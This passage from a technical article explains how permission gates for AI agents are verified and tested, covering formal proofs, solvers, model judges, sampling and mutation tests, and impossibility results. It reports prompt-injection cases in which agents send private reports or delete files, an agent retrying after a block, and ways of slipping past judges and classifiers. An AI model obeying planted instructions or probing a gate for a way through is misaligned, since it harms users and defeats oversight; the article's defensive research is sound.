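This makes the rules risky to edit. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, its second lets it delete file A once, and it deletes A and then B. If someone extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, so the agent can't then delete B. The agent can also delete A twice, which it couldn't before. Comparing the two versions one call at a time would miss the lost workflow, because each single deletion that the old rules allowed is still possible at the start.

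Agenra's check compares the remaining quotas under the old and new rules. It has to show that whenever the old quotas cover a call, the new ones do too, and that this remains true after the call is deducted from both. The researchers tried the check on 51 revisions they had written. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. In one example, an agent was supposed to send a report only once, and raising its quota preserved every workflow but allowed a second approved send.

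In tests with hidden instructions and no guard, a Qwen model sent a private report without permission in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand. The attacks still disrupted the work. With or without a guard, Qwen finished 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes finished 10.

The Lean gate added little delay. A workflow of three to five calls took 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds, including the time to run the tools, compared with 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds for a Python version of the gate. Setting up each task took another 22 milliseconds. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the rules and runs the tools, so mistakes there could still let a bad call through.

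### Testing production code against a proved model

AWS instead wrote Cedar's production code in Rust, a widely used language, and proved properties of a separate model in Lean. *How We Built Cedar* gives three reasons: few developers know Lean, debugging a deployed Lean program might mean searching through automatically generated C code, and the tools for proving Rust code correct could not yet handle a program like Cedar.

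The Lean model has about 1,700 lines, and the Rust code has 15,700. AWS's developers proved that in the model a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit rule, a call with no matching permit rule is denied, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. They also proved that rules that pass Cedar's validator never cause type errors, such as comparing a number with a name.

The developers check the Rust code against the model by running both on millions of random inputs and looking for disagreements. Purely random rules would mostly refer to data that doesn't exist, so they would test little except the error handling. The developers therefore generate a description of the data first, then rules and requests that fit it. Each of these tests runs for six hours a day, and AWS releases a new version only if the model and the code agree.

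Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. Random testing found 21 more across Cedar, including one in an outside package that read internet addresses. Some of the 21 were in the parser, which turns a rule's text into data. The parser has no Lean model, so the proofs don't show that Cedar reads rules correctly.

During testing, the Rust code took a median of 10 microseconds per decision and the Lean model took 6, so speed was not a reason to avoid running the Lean model. By deploying the Rust code instead, AWS gave up a proof that the deployed code always matches the model, since the tests could miss a disagreement on some rare input.

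### Contracts before and after a call

The gates above check each call before the tool runs. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also checks the result. Like the workflow steps in Lean4Agent, each tool has a contract, with a precondition for the call and a postcondition for the result. A result that fails the postcondition doesn't enter the gate's record of trusted facts, so an empty reply from an order lookup can't be recorded as a fact about the order.

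On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real tools, the contracts rejected 29.4% of calls, 17.6% before execution and 11.8% after. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, average task success was 57.0%. It fell to 52.5% without the preconditions, 46.2% without the postconditions and 37.6% without either. On another benchmark, the full system reduced the average number of tool calls from 6.78 to 4.21.

These figures measure how well the agent works, not how many forbidden writes it makes. A postcondition is checked after the tool runs, so it can't stop a write. If the refund tool pays the customer and returns a garbled receipt, discarding the receipt doesn't reverse the payment. The agent may then try again and pay twice, so a write still needs its precondition and a reservation.

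### Asking a solver about each call

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used the solver itself to decide whether each call runs. They translated the airline policy of τ²-bench into formulas with help from a language model and corrected the result by hand. When the agent proposes a call, another language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation. Z3 then looks for values that satisfy the policy, the extracted facts and the statement that the call is allowed. If such values exist, the call runs. Otherwise, the agent gets the conflicting conditions and up to three chances to revise its plan.

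About half of the unguarded agent's writes were invalid. The solver reduced this to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct writes. Success on a single attempt stayed about the same, but the agent became more consistent. Requiring it to complete a task four times in a row lowered success by 26% with the solver, compared with 40% without it. Winston and colleagues don't report how long the queries took.

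One likely reason the solver let so many invalid writes through is that the query searched for values that would allow the call. Suppose the shop's gate has the rule a = ¬w ∨ c, and the language model finds nothing in the conversation about confirmation. The solver can then choose c = 1, which satisfies the formula, and the refund runs. A safer query searches for values that fit the known facts but make the rules deny the call. Here c = 0 is such a value, so the gate should refuse.

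The translation can cause the same kind of problem. An early version of the airline rules allowed a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking but didn't state that later cancellations need another reason, so the solver could treat a later cancellation as allowed. The researchers repaired such rules after running the benchmark. The extracted facts can also be wrong, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

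If all the facts are available, the gate can simply evaluate the rules, as Cedar does, and doesn't need a solver at this point.

### Gates that use a language model as judge

For companies that would rather write their rules in ordinary English, Google Cloud offers semantic governance policies, in which a language model judges each proposed call. The gateway intercepts the agent model's response and sends the judge the proposed call, the company's rules and the conversation. The judge checks whether the call complies with the rules and, by default, whether it matches what the user asked for. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message.

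The second check is whether the user asked for the action, which is hard to write as a formula. In an example from Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, a finance agent reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it, so the company didn't have to foresee this particular attack.

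But a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security warns that the same call may get different verdicts, and recommends reviewing verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them. The service, which is still in preview, also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. A company that streams its model's output could therefore believe that the service checks every call when it checks none.

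A solver also cannot check such rules for every case, because the service never translates them into a formal language. Google Cloud's example is a rule against automatic refunds above 75 dollars. A one-line comparison would enforce that limit exactly, so a language model seems unnecessary here.

A better arrangement is to require approval from both an ordinary gate and the judge, and Google Cloud itself presents the service as an addition to access controls. If j means that the judge approves the call, the shop's decision becomes

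a = (¬w ∨ c) ∧ j.

The gate still never allows an unconfirmed write, whatever the judge decides, because j can only turn an allowed call into a denied one. The proof of that property therefore still holds, but a proof that every confirmed write goes through fails, since the judge may deny one by mistake.

### Checking the solver's own answer

The analysis before deployment can also be wrong. Torlak proved that the programs around the solver in five Cedar checks are correct, though those proofs assume the solver's answers are right. Anyone can test a counterexample on the rules, but if the solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", the shop gets a false proof and has nothing to inspect.

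The remedy is to check the solver's log of learned clauses, the certificate described earlier, with a separate program. For "no unconfirmed write goes through", the solver starts with four clauses:

1. ¬a ∨ ¬w ∨ c (part of the gate's rule)
2. w
3. ¬c
4. a

The log needs only the line "contradiction, using 2, 3, 4, 1". The checker sets w to true, c to false and a to true, and finds that every part of clause 1 is false. Longer proofs first add intermediate clauses. For example, a line can add x from x ∨ y and x ∨ ¬y. To check that line, the checker assumes that x is false. The first clause then forces y to be true, which makes the second clause false. Each line lists the clauses it needs in order, so the checker never has to search and can be simple enough for someone to prove it correct.

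For arithmetic, the log has another kind of line, which lists a number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. For example, the log can show this way that an amount can't be both at most 500 and above 1,000. Both multipliers are 1, and adding amount ≤ 500 to −amount < −1,000 gives 0 < −500, which is false.

Philipp extended Z3 to write such logs and had AI agents build checkers for them, with proofs that the checkers are correct. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers from the verification of 20 software packages. This took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification. The shop would only need to run the checkers when its rules change, so they wouldn't slow down individual calls.

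The project also found errors that justify the concern about solvers. Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula about the size of a set. One existing proof checker accepted a log that contained an unjustified claim of contradiction. Another solver, Sundance, ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced a valid proof of a different problem from the one in its input. A checker therefore has to read the original query itself and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions in that query.

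Philipp's SMT checkers don't yet accept queries about text. They could certify a proof about the shop's refund limit if its query used the supported format, but they can't yet certify the proof about paths in /shop/reports, because paths are text.

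## Comparing proof with testing by sampling

The shop could test its gate by sampling instead of proof, which means running a finite number of chosen or random cases and counting the failures. For example, it could send the gate a thousand refund calls and go live if there are no wrong decisions. Sampling needs no model of the rules, and most software teams already know how to do it. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the faults are and on whether anyone is looking for them.

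### What a clean test run establishes

If the gate gives the wrong answer on a fraction p of calls, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 tests, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. More generally, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A gate that passes 1,000 tests could therefore still get about 30 refunds a month wrong at a shop that handles 10,000. Lowering the bound to one wrong refund a month would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

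Random tests are worst at finding faults that need a rare combination of conditions. If a fault appears only when 12 yes-or-no conditions take one exact combination, a uniform random test has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. The chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is (1 − 1/4,096)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 12,270 tests. Testing every combination once takes only 4,096 tests and is certain to find the fault, so it is better than random testing at this size. With 30 conditions, there are over a billion combinations, and a 95% chance of finding the fault takes about 3.2 billion random tests, so a solver is the practical choice.

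*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the same formula to rules that random play rarely triggers, and points to methods that sample rare events more often. These methods work well if the tester knows roughly where to look. John's rule, for example, was wrong only at exactly 500 dollars. A run of 1,000 tests that draws whole-dollar amounts at random from 0 to 8,191 has an 89% chance of missing the mistake, while a tester who tries 499, 500 and 501 finds it.

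### Attackers and agents that retry

An average failure rate describes how often the gate fails for callers who aren't looking for failures. An attacker can vary a call until one version gets through, then reuse it. If 0.3% of the variations get past the gate, 1,000 random attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An agent can do the same without bad intent, because it often responds to a refusal by changing the call. In the run that Yu and colleagues described, the agent deleted file 1 after the gate blocked it from deleting file 11.

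If a language model decides which calls to allow, an agent may get a refused call through just by repeating it. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models that controlled a smart-home door lock. They gave each model the full written policy and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0.7. For two of the models, the verdict on 26 of 60 requests that they should have refused depended on the random seed. If a judge wrongly allows a call 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, an agent that tries seven times has a better than even chance of getting the call allowed. An ordinary gate gives an identical call the same verdict every time unless the facts have changed.

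The average also depends on which bad calls the tester includes. With its randomness turned off, one of the models, Gemma 31B, refused all 72 requests in which a value was clearly wrong. But it unlocked the door in all 8 tests where the only error was capitalisation, such as "Phone" instead of "phone". It would have scored perfectly on a test suite with only clearly wrong values.

Tests may also miss whole kinds of attack. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a gate that blocked every unauthorized call in its evaluation. When 10% of the confirmation records were forged, however, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

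An attack test may also never reach the gate. If the model ignores a planted instruction, it never issues the bad call, and the test counts as a success even if the gate would have allowed the call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing the defence without the agent. It uses 10,471 tests generated from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Each test submits a single call to the defence at a particular point in a task and is labelled with whether the defence should allow it. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed this update, but it also allowed one that set the rent to 0.01.

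With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, the five defences in the study, in their standard setups, allowed between 8% and 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by the harm each call could do. AgentDojo's usual attack would not have revealed this, because it never succeeded against the researchers' agent, even without a defence.

Ten thousand tests of this kind are not all independent, because several of the defences rely on one policy or program that a model writes for each task, and a mistake in it can affect every test for that task. The scores barely changed when Sharma and colleagues used only a quarter of the tests. If the sample is effectively the 97 tasks, even a perfect result could not rule out faults in up to about 3% of similar tasks.

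### Solver, random tests and model judges on the same rules

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares the methods on CIV-Bench, a benchmark of 832 small clinical rule sets and state machines. Each comes with a safety property, which 612 violate and 220 satisfy.

The researchers generated the items with a program and planted the faults. In one kind of fault, a safety rule blocks a dangerous drug for patients on blood thinners, but a rule with higher priority allows it. In another, the system closes the entry for an unmet social need in a patient's record after a particular sequence of visits, although nobody has dealt with the need. A set of harder items hides one faulty rule among many irrelevant ones. To establish the right answers without a solver, the researchers checked every input of each rule set and every reachable state of each state machine. They also replayed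 a concrete violation for each faulty item.

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 (100%) | 0 | 3 milliseconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 (93.0%) | 0 | 4 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 (100%) | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 (98.4%) | 11 | 30.2 seconds |

Random testing passed 43 faulty items as safe. It found every fault that needed at most four conditions or visits to coincide, but only 56.5% of those that needed six and 35.7% of those that needed twelve. These percentages are rough because there were few of the deepest faults. Of the 43 missed faults, 27 needed a specific sequence of events over several visits. With five possible events at each step, six steps give 15,625 sequences, whereas six yes-or-no conditions have only 64 combinations, which 1,000 random tests would almost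 certainly cover.

Three physicians also reviewed 30 of the items. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations. Random testing found 18, and the solver and GPT-5.5 each found all 20. The physicians, like random testing, mostly missed the deeper faults.

The researchers had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the model judges, but GPT-5.5 found just as many. Anyone could check a violation it reported by replaying the counterexample, but it gave no proof when it reported that a property holds. It made no errors on 832 items, though by the 3/n rule its error rate on similar items could still be as high as about 0.4%. It also took about 2,000 times as long as the solver. A strong model therefore seems a reasonable way to look for faults, especially in rules that nobody has formalised yet, but a poor way to show that there are none.

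The solver's result also needed testing. For a while, the program that called the solver reported "holds" when the solver had run out of time. The researchers found this error by comparing the program's verdicts with the known answers.

The clinical rules are similar in form to tool permissions. CIV-Bench's rule sets resolve conflicts by priority or by the first match, as agents' gates do, and its state machines resemble the session histories that some gates keep. The mistakes are similar too. The researchers also encoded three published medical guidelines and introduced a realistic error into each. One guideline requires urgent treatment in pregnancy if either of two blood pressure readings is very high. Changing "or" to "and" left a patient with only one high reading untreated. AWS's permit for gold and platinum customers contained the same mistake.

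The percentages generalize less well. The researchers chose how many deep faults to plant, and a different mix would change the 93%. The items use only yes-or-no values, ordered lists and whole numbers within fixed limits, so they provide little evidence about file paths and other text, which are hardest for solvers. None of the rule sets came from a working system.

### Trying 378,000 states on a real gate

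Zhan and colleagues also built a gate for smart-home agents and tested its code on a large grid of cases. The gate's rule for unlocking the front door has seven conditions. For example, a trusted agent must have granted permission to the agent making the request, a sensor must have detected the resident less than 30 seconds ago, and the house must not be in vacation mode.

For each condition, the test used one to three acceptable values and two to six unacceptable ones. The unacceptable values included missing fields, look-alike spellings, a sensor reading exactly 30 seconds old and a reading with a future timestamp. Combining all the values gives 378,000 states. The gate admitted exactly the 54 states in which every value was acceptable. For each state it refused, it listed exactly the conditions that failed.

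Only one state in 7,000 should unlock the door, so a random sample of 1,000 states from this grid has an 87% chance of containing none of them. A broken gate that refuses everything would probably pass such a test.

The researchers then generated 200,000 random states by replacing each field with a junk value 20% of the time. They compared the gate's decisions with those of a separately written program for the same rule, much as AWS compares Cedar's production code with its Lean model. The two programs agreed on every state.

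The grid is exhaustive only for the values someone put into it. A text field has endless possible values, so the result doesn't cover a spelling that nobody listed. An SMT solver could cover every spelling, but only in a model of the gate, whereas the grid runs the gate's actual code. Doing both is easy for a gate this small.

### Planting faults to test the tests

If a test suite finds no faults, either there are none or the suite can't detect them. Programmers distinguish the two with mutation testing, in which they plant faults and count how many the suite catches. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) applies this to agents' prompts and treats each undetected fault as a sign of a missing test.

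Zhan and colleagues wrote eight faulty versions of their gate. One accepted sensor readings from the future, one accepted a reading exactly 30 seconds old, one ignored the rules that deny access, and one took the sender's identity from the message instead of from the trusted connection. All eight versions failed at least one of their checks.

Ordinary test suites do much worse on permissions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten workflows and ran the agents 29,601 times. Of these faults, 177 could lead an agent to make a call that the original workflow forbade. Three simple test suites, designed to imitate common practice, caught 40% to 56% of those 177.

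The suites were even worse at detecting deleted restrictions, catching only 19% to 28% of them. Deleting a restriction doesn't break any task, and an agent doing ordinary work seldom tries the forbidden tool. A larger suite with a separate test for every restriction caught everything, partly because the researchers counted a fault as detectable only if one of that suite's tests could reveal it. Even so, a test suite needs a test that tries to make each forbidden call.

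Testers should also break down the suite's results by rule. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) points out that a defect can only change the results of scenarios it reaches. If only 3 of 100 scenarios involve refunds to frozen accounts, a fault in that rule can lower the overall pass rate by at most three percentage points, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance.

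Tests of permitted calls need variety as well. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), a language model wrote a program to check an agent's calls, along with tests for the program. The program passed those tests but then rejected 4 of 9 valid cases. It wrongly required the agent to specify a setting that the tool fills in by default. The tests didn't reveal this error because every valid call in them specified that setting.

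The shop can also plant faults in its rules to find out whether its list of properties is missing any. Suppose the gate's rule is a = ¬w ∨ c, and the only property is that no unconfirmed write goes through. Deleting c gives a = ¬w, which blocks every write. The property still holds, so the check misses the fault, which shows that the shop forgot to require that confirmed writes go through.

Some planted faults survive the tests because they don't change how the rule set behaves. Deleting the redundant rule R2 is an example. In ordinary programs it can be very hard to tell such a harmless change from a fault that the tests missed, but the shop can run a solver to check whether two versions of a rule set are equivalent.

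In *Secure Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) searched a small model of an environment in which an AI system learns and uses tools, covering 6,262 states and about 72 million transitions. When they removed the check that a tool permit has not expired, no property failed. The change was harmless because another part of the program already cancelled expired permits. When they removed both safeguards, the search found the fault.

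The same search exposed a gap in the properties. The original program satisfied all six but allowed 21,708 tool calls and data exports without confirmation that the instruction behind them came from a trusted source. A malicious web page could therefore have prompted such a call. Drechsler and Plump added one line to the program, and a new search found no such calls.

Testing with planted faults can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that its checker rejected all 24 faulty versions of a permission profile, but cautions that this doesn't show that the profile lists every route an agent could take in a real installation.

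### What only running the agent can reveal

A test run uses the real model, tools and data, so it can expose faults that the formal model leaves out. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made some tools return errors or malformed data, and in other workflows they deleted an agent's instructions. None of these changes affected the permissions or the links between agents, so comparing the specifications would not have revealed them. Many still changed which tools the agents used or whether they finished the task.

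Test runs also measure how often the agent still completes its ordinary tasks. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Progent and another defence, AC4A, allowed nearly the same weighted share of unneeded calls (10.3% and 11.1%), but the agent completed 87.6% of its ordinary tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. If someone had listed the calls that each task needs, a solver could have found calls that AC4A's rules wrongly block, but it could not have found the completion rate.

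Running the agent can also show that a permission is unnecessary. *Aletheia* (2026) removes one permission at a time from a coding agent and runs the task again. If the agent still succeeds, the task didn't need that permission. If it fails, the permission may have been necessary, but the agent may also have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. The agent may be able to do without each of several permissions but not without all of them, for instance if either of two tools would do the job.

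### Which method to use, and when

| Question | Method | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rules ever allow a forbidden write or block a necessary one? | solver, or a full table for small rule sets | no such case exists in the model |
| Did an edit change any decision? | solver | the old and new rules are equivalent |
| Would the properties and tests catch a mistake? | planted faults | they catch the mistakes someone planted |
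| Does the gate's code follow the rules? | a grid of cases, and random comparison with a second program | the code is right on the cases tried |
| Can the agent still do its job? | repeated runs with the gate in place | an estimated success rate for similar tasks |
| Do the tools and the agent behave as expected, including under attack? | runs in a test environment | no failure in these runs, with a bound of about 3/n if they are independent and typical |

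The shop should run the solver first, because it takes milliseconds and a fault in the rules would make later tests with a live agent partly worthless. It should then plant faults in the rules and add properties until every harmful change makes at least one property fail. After that, it can test the gate's code on a grid of cases that includes boundaries, missing values and near misses.

Runs of the real agent are worth paying for only after that. Replaying the rules over recorded conversations is the cheapest start, because it needs no new runs. The next step is live runs in a test environment, with both ordinary tasks and attacks. The shop can use 3/n to decide how many runs it needs. To claim that fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks lead to a wrong write, it needs about 300 independent runs of such tasks with no wrong writes.

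If one of these runs ends in a refund that the rules allowed but the shop didn't want, it is better to write the general property that the refund violated, repair the rule and run the solver again than to patch the rule until that one test passes. Such patching could produce a policy that fits only the tests, which is the problem that motivated Google's checker for CEL.

The repaired rules then need to be tested on new runs that were not used in the repair. Garrone (2026) did this with a simulated inventory system in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*. One repair solved its problem, but Garrone rejected other, partly successful repairs because they broke other limits.

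## What a proof about the rules leaves uncovered

Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, said that a proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, Computertrends reports. Bice also called Greenlight just one tool in a toolbox, and said that AWS shares responsibility for agents' safety with its customers. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, was less cautious at Greenlight's launch, where he said that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb.

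How much a proof covers depends on its world model. In *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Bice compares an airline's agent to a chess player. The rules of chess fix every legal move, so a program can check whether any of them exposes the king. The airline's equivalent is a rule never to leave a passenger stranded, and the proof is that no counterexample exists among "every possible move within that world model". But a storm or an agent that does nothing can also strand a passenger, and neither involves a tool call that a gate could block. The gate can enforce a narrower rule, such as "don't cancel a booking until the passenger has another seat", and the airline has to decide whether that is close enough to what it wants.

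AWS also sells a related service that uses a solver to check a chatbot's statements. AWS warns that this service checks text exactly as it receives it, even if an attacker has manipulated it, and refers customers to separate filters for such attacks.

### Proving the wrong rule

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days. The employee who formalises it counts from the day of the order, but the shop meant the day of delivery. The same employee then writes the property "no refund goes through after 30 days", again counting from the order. The solver proves the property, but customers whose parcels took two weeks to arrive have only 16 days after delivery to get a refund.

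The facts can be as ambiguous as the rules. In an example from Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, a benefit is open to employees whose contract covers at least a fifth of full-time hours. One employee says they spend 20% of their time at work, apart from some time off last year. The 20% may refer to the contract or only to the hours the employee actually works, and eligibility depends on which is meant. Comparing several translations, as AWS's chatbot service does, can reveal the ambiguity. But translations that agree may still share a mistake, just as several translators of the refund policy might all count from the order.

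Few people seem to have measured how often policies are translated incorrectly. In tests, Vatsa and colleagues found an error rate of 34% when a language model wrote Cedar rules directly, and 11% when a person or a model first approved the requirements piece by piece. Yu and colleagues counted only faults that a compiler can detect, so they would have missed a rule with the wrong start date.

These rates matter more as the number of policies grows. Help Net Security reports that LoanLogics, a mortgage audit company, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. At an error rate of 11%, about 110 of every 1,000 would be translated incorrectly, though mortgage rules may be easier or harder to translate than the test cases.

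The best remedy is to have a second person write the properties from the original policy, without seeing the rules. That person may count the return period from delivery, and the solver would then produce a counterexample, such as a parcel that arrived on day 14 and came back on day 35. Showing such borderline cases to the policy's owner also helps, because the owner can judge them without reading a formula. But a company may not have a single policy to translate. Computertrends reports that Bice declined to estimate how long the translation takes, because legal, financial and other teams have requirements that may contradict each other. Greenlight can help find the contradictions, but people have to resolve them.

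### Harm within the rules

A correct rule can also allow a harmful call. Suppose a bank lets a customer's agent pay any account the customer has paid before. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to pay the landlord a second time this month, the gate allows the payment because the landlord is a known payee. Something similar happened in a few of the attacked runs Yu and colleagues examined.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents' trust and permissions, gives the example of an agent that may read email. The agent can use this permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. The two calls may be identical, so no rule about a single call can distinguish them. The difference is in what the agent does with the result, which is one reason for rules about sequences of calls.

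The bank can block the second payment by issuing a narrower permit, such as one to pay this landlord 1,200 dollars once in December. But someone has to issue each permit, and a customer who must approve every one may save little effort by using the agent. Bice told Computertrends that approving every step doesn't scale, citing an airline with 100,000 booking changes a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers daily. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only where a mistake that the rules allow would be expensive or irreversible.

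A gate can also examine what a call contains. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who is allowed to create tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work, and asks for one that contains a social security number. A rule about identity allows this call, but a rule about personal data blocks it. To apply the second rule, the gate has to recognise personal data, which usually requires a classifier.

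### Conditions that a classifier decides

A classifier is a trained model that assigns a text to a category, often with a score between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of condition by how much a check before deployment can prove about them:

| Kind of condition | Example | What the check can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | the user is a developer, or the message contains a certain word | which combinations of conditions can occur |
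| Similarity of meaning | the message resembles "write code" or "fix bug" | whether two conditions can hold together, under assumptions about how the software represents meaning |
| Classifier | the message contains personal data | nothing about which messages the classifier will flag, so only testing remains |

To measure similarity, a model turns each text into a point in a high-dimensional space, where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. A condition holds if the message's point is close enough to the point of an example phrase. Suppose one condition requires a distance of at most 2 from phrase A and another requires a distance of at most 3 from phrase B. If A and B are more than 5 apart, no message can satisfy both conditions, because the route from A to B through that message would be shorter than the distance between them. This proves that the two rules can't conflict,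 but not that the model places requests for code near "write code".

When two such conditions might overlap, the language can convert their scores into shares that add up to 1. A condition holds only if its share exceeds one half, so at most one of the two can hold. If the scores are equal, neither holds and the default applies. Each call therefore gets a single answer, but that answer may be wrong.

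Even that limited kind of reasoning is unavailable with classifiers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model break its safety rules, that the classifier scores at only 0.05. Because the score is below the gate's threshold, the gate lets the message through. The audit log correctly records the score, the threshold and the rule, so someone who reads it would find no error.

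In the shop's model, let d mean that an email contains personal data and k that the classifier flags it, and suppose the gate blocks every flagged email. The solver can prove that no flagged email goes out. But if the property is that no email containing personal data goes out, the solver returns the counterexample d = 1, k = 0, an email with personal data that the classifier missed, because nothing in the formula connects d and k. There is a similar gap between a file's path and its real location, which a gate can close by resolving the path, but no exact procedure exists for finding personal data in free text.

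The shop can still measure how often the classifier is wrong. If it misses 2% of emails that contain personal data and the agent tries to send 500 such emails, about 10 will get out, or more if an attacker has found wordings that the classifier misses. For the most important properties, it is safer to choose rules whose proof holds whichever answer the classifier gives, as with the language-model judge that could only turn permission into refusal.

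### Tools that can do almost anything

A rule that checks only the name of a shell tool must either allow every command or refuse every command. Checking the command's text as well helps a little. The shop could refuse any command that contains "rm", the usual instruction for deleting files, but the agent could write a script that deletes them another way and run it as "tidy.py". Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that every program has infinitely many equivalents, since anyone can add parts that never run. A list of forbidden programs can therefore never be complete.

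The usual reply is to replace the general tool with narrow ones. Hong, She and colleagues tried this in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* with a medical-records agent based on GPT-5. One version had two general tools, GET and POST, and composed its own requests to the records system. The other had eight tools, one for each operation. Neither version blocked anything. The agent broke at least one rule in 39% of ordinary runs with the general tools and 23% with the narrow ones. When a simulated user tried to trick the agent, the shares were 78% and 62%. Narrow tools alone were not enough, but they made precise rules easier to write, because a rule can refer to ordering a drug instead of to any request sent with POST.

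Some agents, such as those that write software, can't do their job without a shell. For these, the rules can restrict the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves, by running them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. Help Net Security reports that Greenlight blocks all network destinations by default and lets teams choose which to allow. The script "tidy.py" could still delete everything inside the sandbox, but it couldn't touch the payroll if that is kept outside. If the sandbox allows access to the company's chat server, the script could also post confidential files there, so each permitted destination gives the agent another way to do harm without breaking the rules.

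### What the impossibility theorems prove

Shi and Du's survey, Franco and Gershenson's paper, and a paper by Pérez-Acle each prove that some way of checking safety is impossible. Their proofs build on the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. If a program D could, someone could write a program G that reads another program's text, uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, G would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so D can't exist.

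The survey by Shi and colleagues applies this to agents as follows:

1. An agent with an external memory can carry out any computation.
2. Suppose a verifier can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever generate an action outside its permissions.
3. Take any program M and input w. Instruct an agent to simulate M on w and, only if M stops, to issue a forbidden deletion.
4. This agent is safe exactly if M never stops on w. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

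Franco and Gershenson attribute the difficulty to the agent's tools. Their agent is a language model connected to a computer that runs any program the model requests, without a time limit. A program counts as dangerous based on what it does, regardless of how it is written. They construct an agent that requests a harmless program p and, once p stops, requests a dangerous program q. This agent is unsafe on exactly the inputs for which p stops. If p can run any other program, there is no general way to decide which inputs those are. They also show that any program that predicts whether agents are safe is wrong about some agent, namely one that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite.

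In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the checker more freedom. It may read the code of each program an assistant writes, with no time limit, but it approves a program only if it finds a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true, so certifying the program would mean proving the conjecture.

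The general argument replaces Goldbach's conjecture with any program M running on an input w. A second program can simulate M on w and then perform the forbidden action, so it is safe exactly when M never stops. Suppose every safe program had a checkable certificate and no unsafe program did. We could then alternate between running M and searching for the second program's certificate. Eventually either M would stop or we would find a certificate showing that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such system of certificates can exist. Violations are easier to prove, because observing the forbidden action is enough.

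### Why a finite rule set escapes them

The survey's theorem is about the actions an agent generates, not the actions that run, so it doesn't support the survey's conclusion that fixed permissions can't govern an agent's behaviour. Suppose the survey's agent sits behind a gate with no permit for the deletion. Even if nobody can predict whether the agent will request the deletion, the gate will block the request if it comes. The proof about the gate's rules doesn't depend on the agent, so it holds for this one too.

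The survey raises the same objection to context-aware gates, because a harmless command that lists files may prepare for a later one that deletes them. A gate that checks every call can allow the listing and refuse the deletion. The objection is stronger when every call in the sequence is individually permitted, and in that case the gate needs a record of earlier calls.

Checking the rule set is also much easier than checking a program. A rule set with only yes-or-no conditions has finitely many cases, each of which takes limited time to evaluate. The time limit is essential. Franco and Gershenson show that a correct table of their agent's unsafe inputs exists for inputs up to any fixed length, but no program can produce these tables for every length, because it might wait forever for an entry. Permission languages are designed to avoid this problem. The one Chen and colleagues describe has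 no loops, recursion or state that changes during evaluation, and Cedar's restrictions keep its analysis decidable, even for amounts and text.

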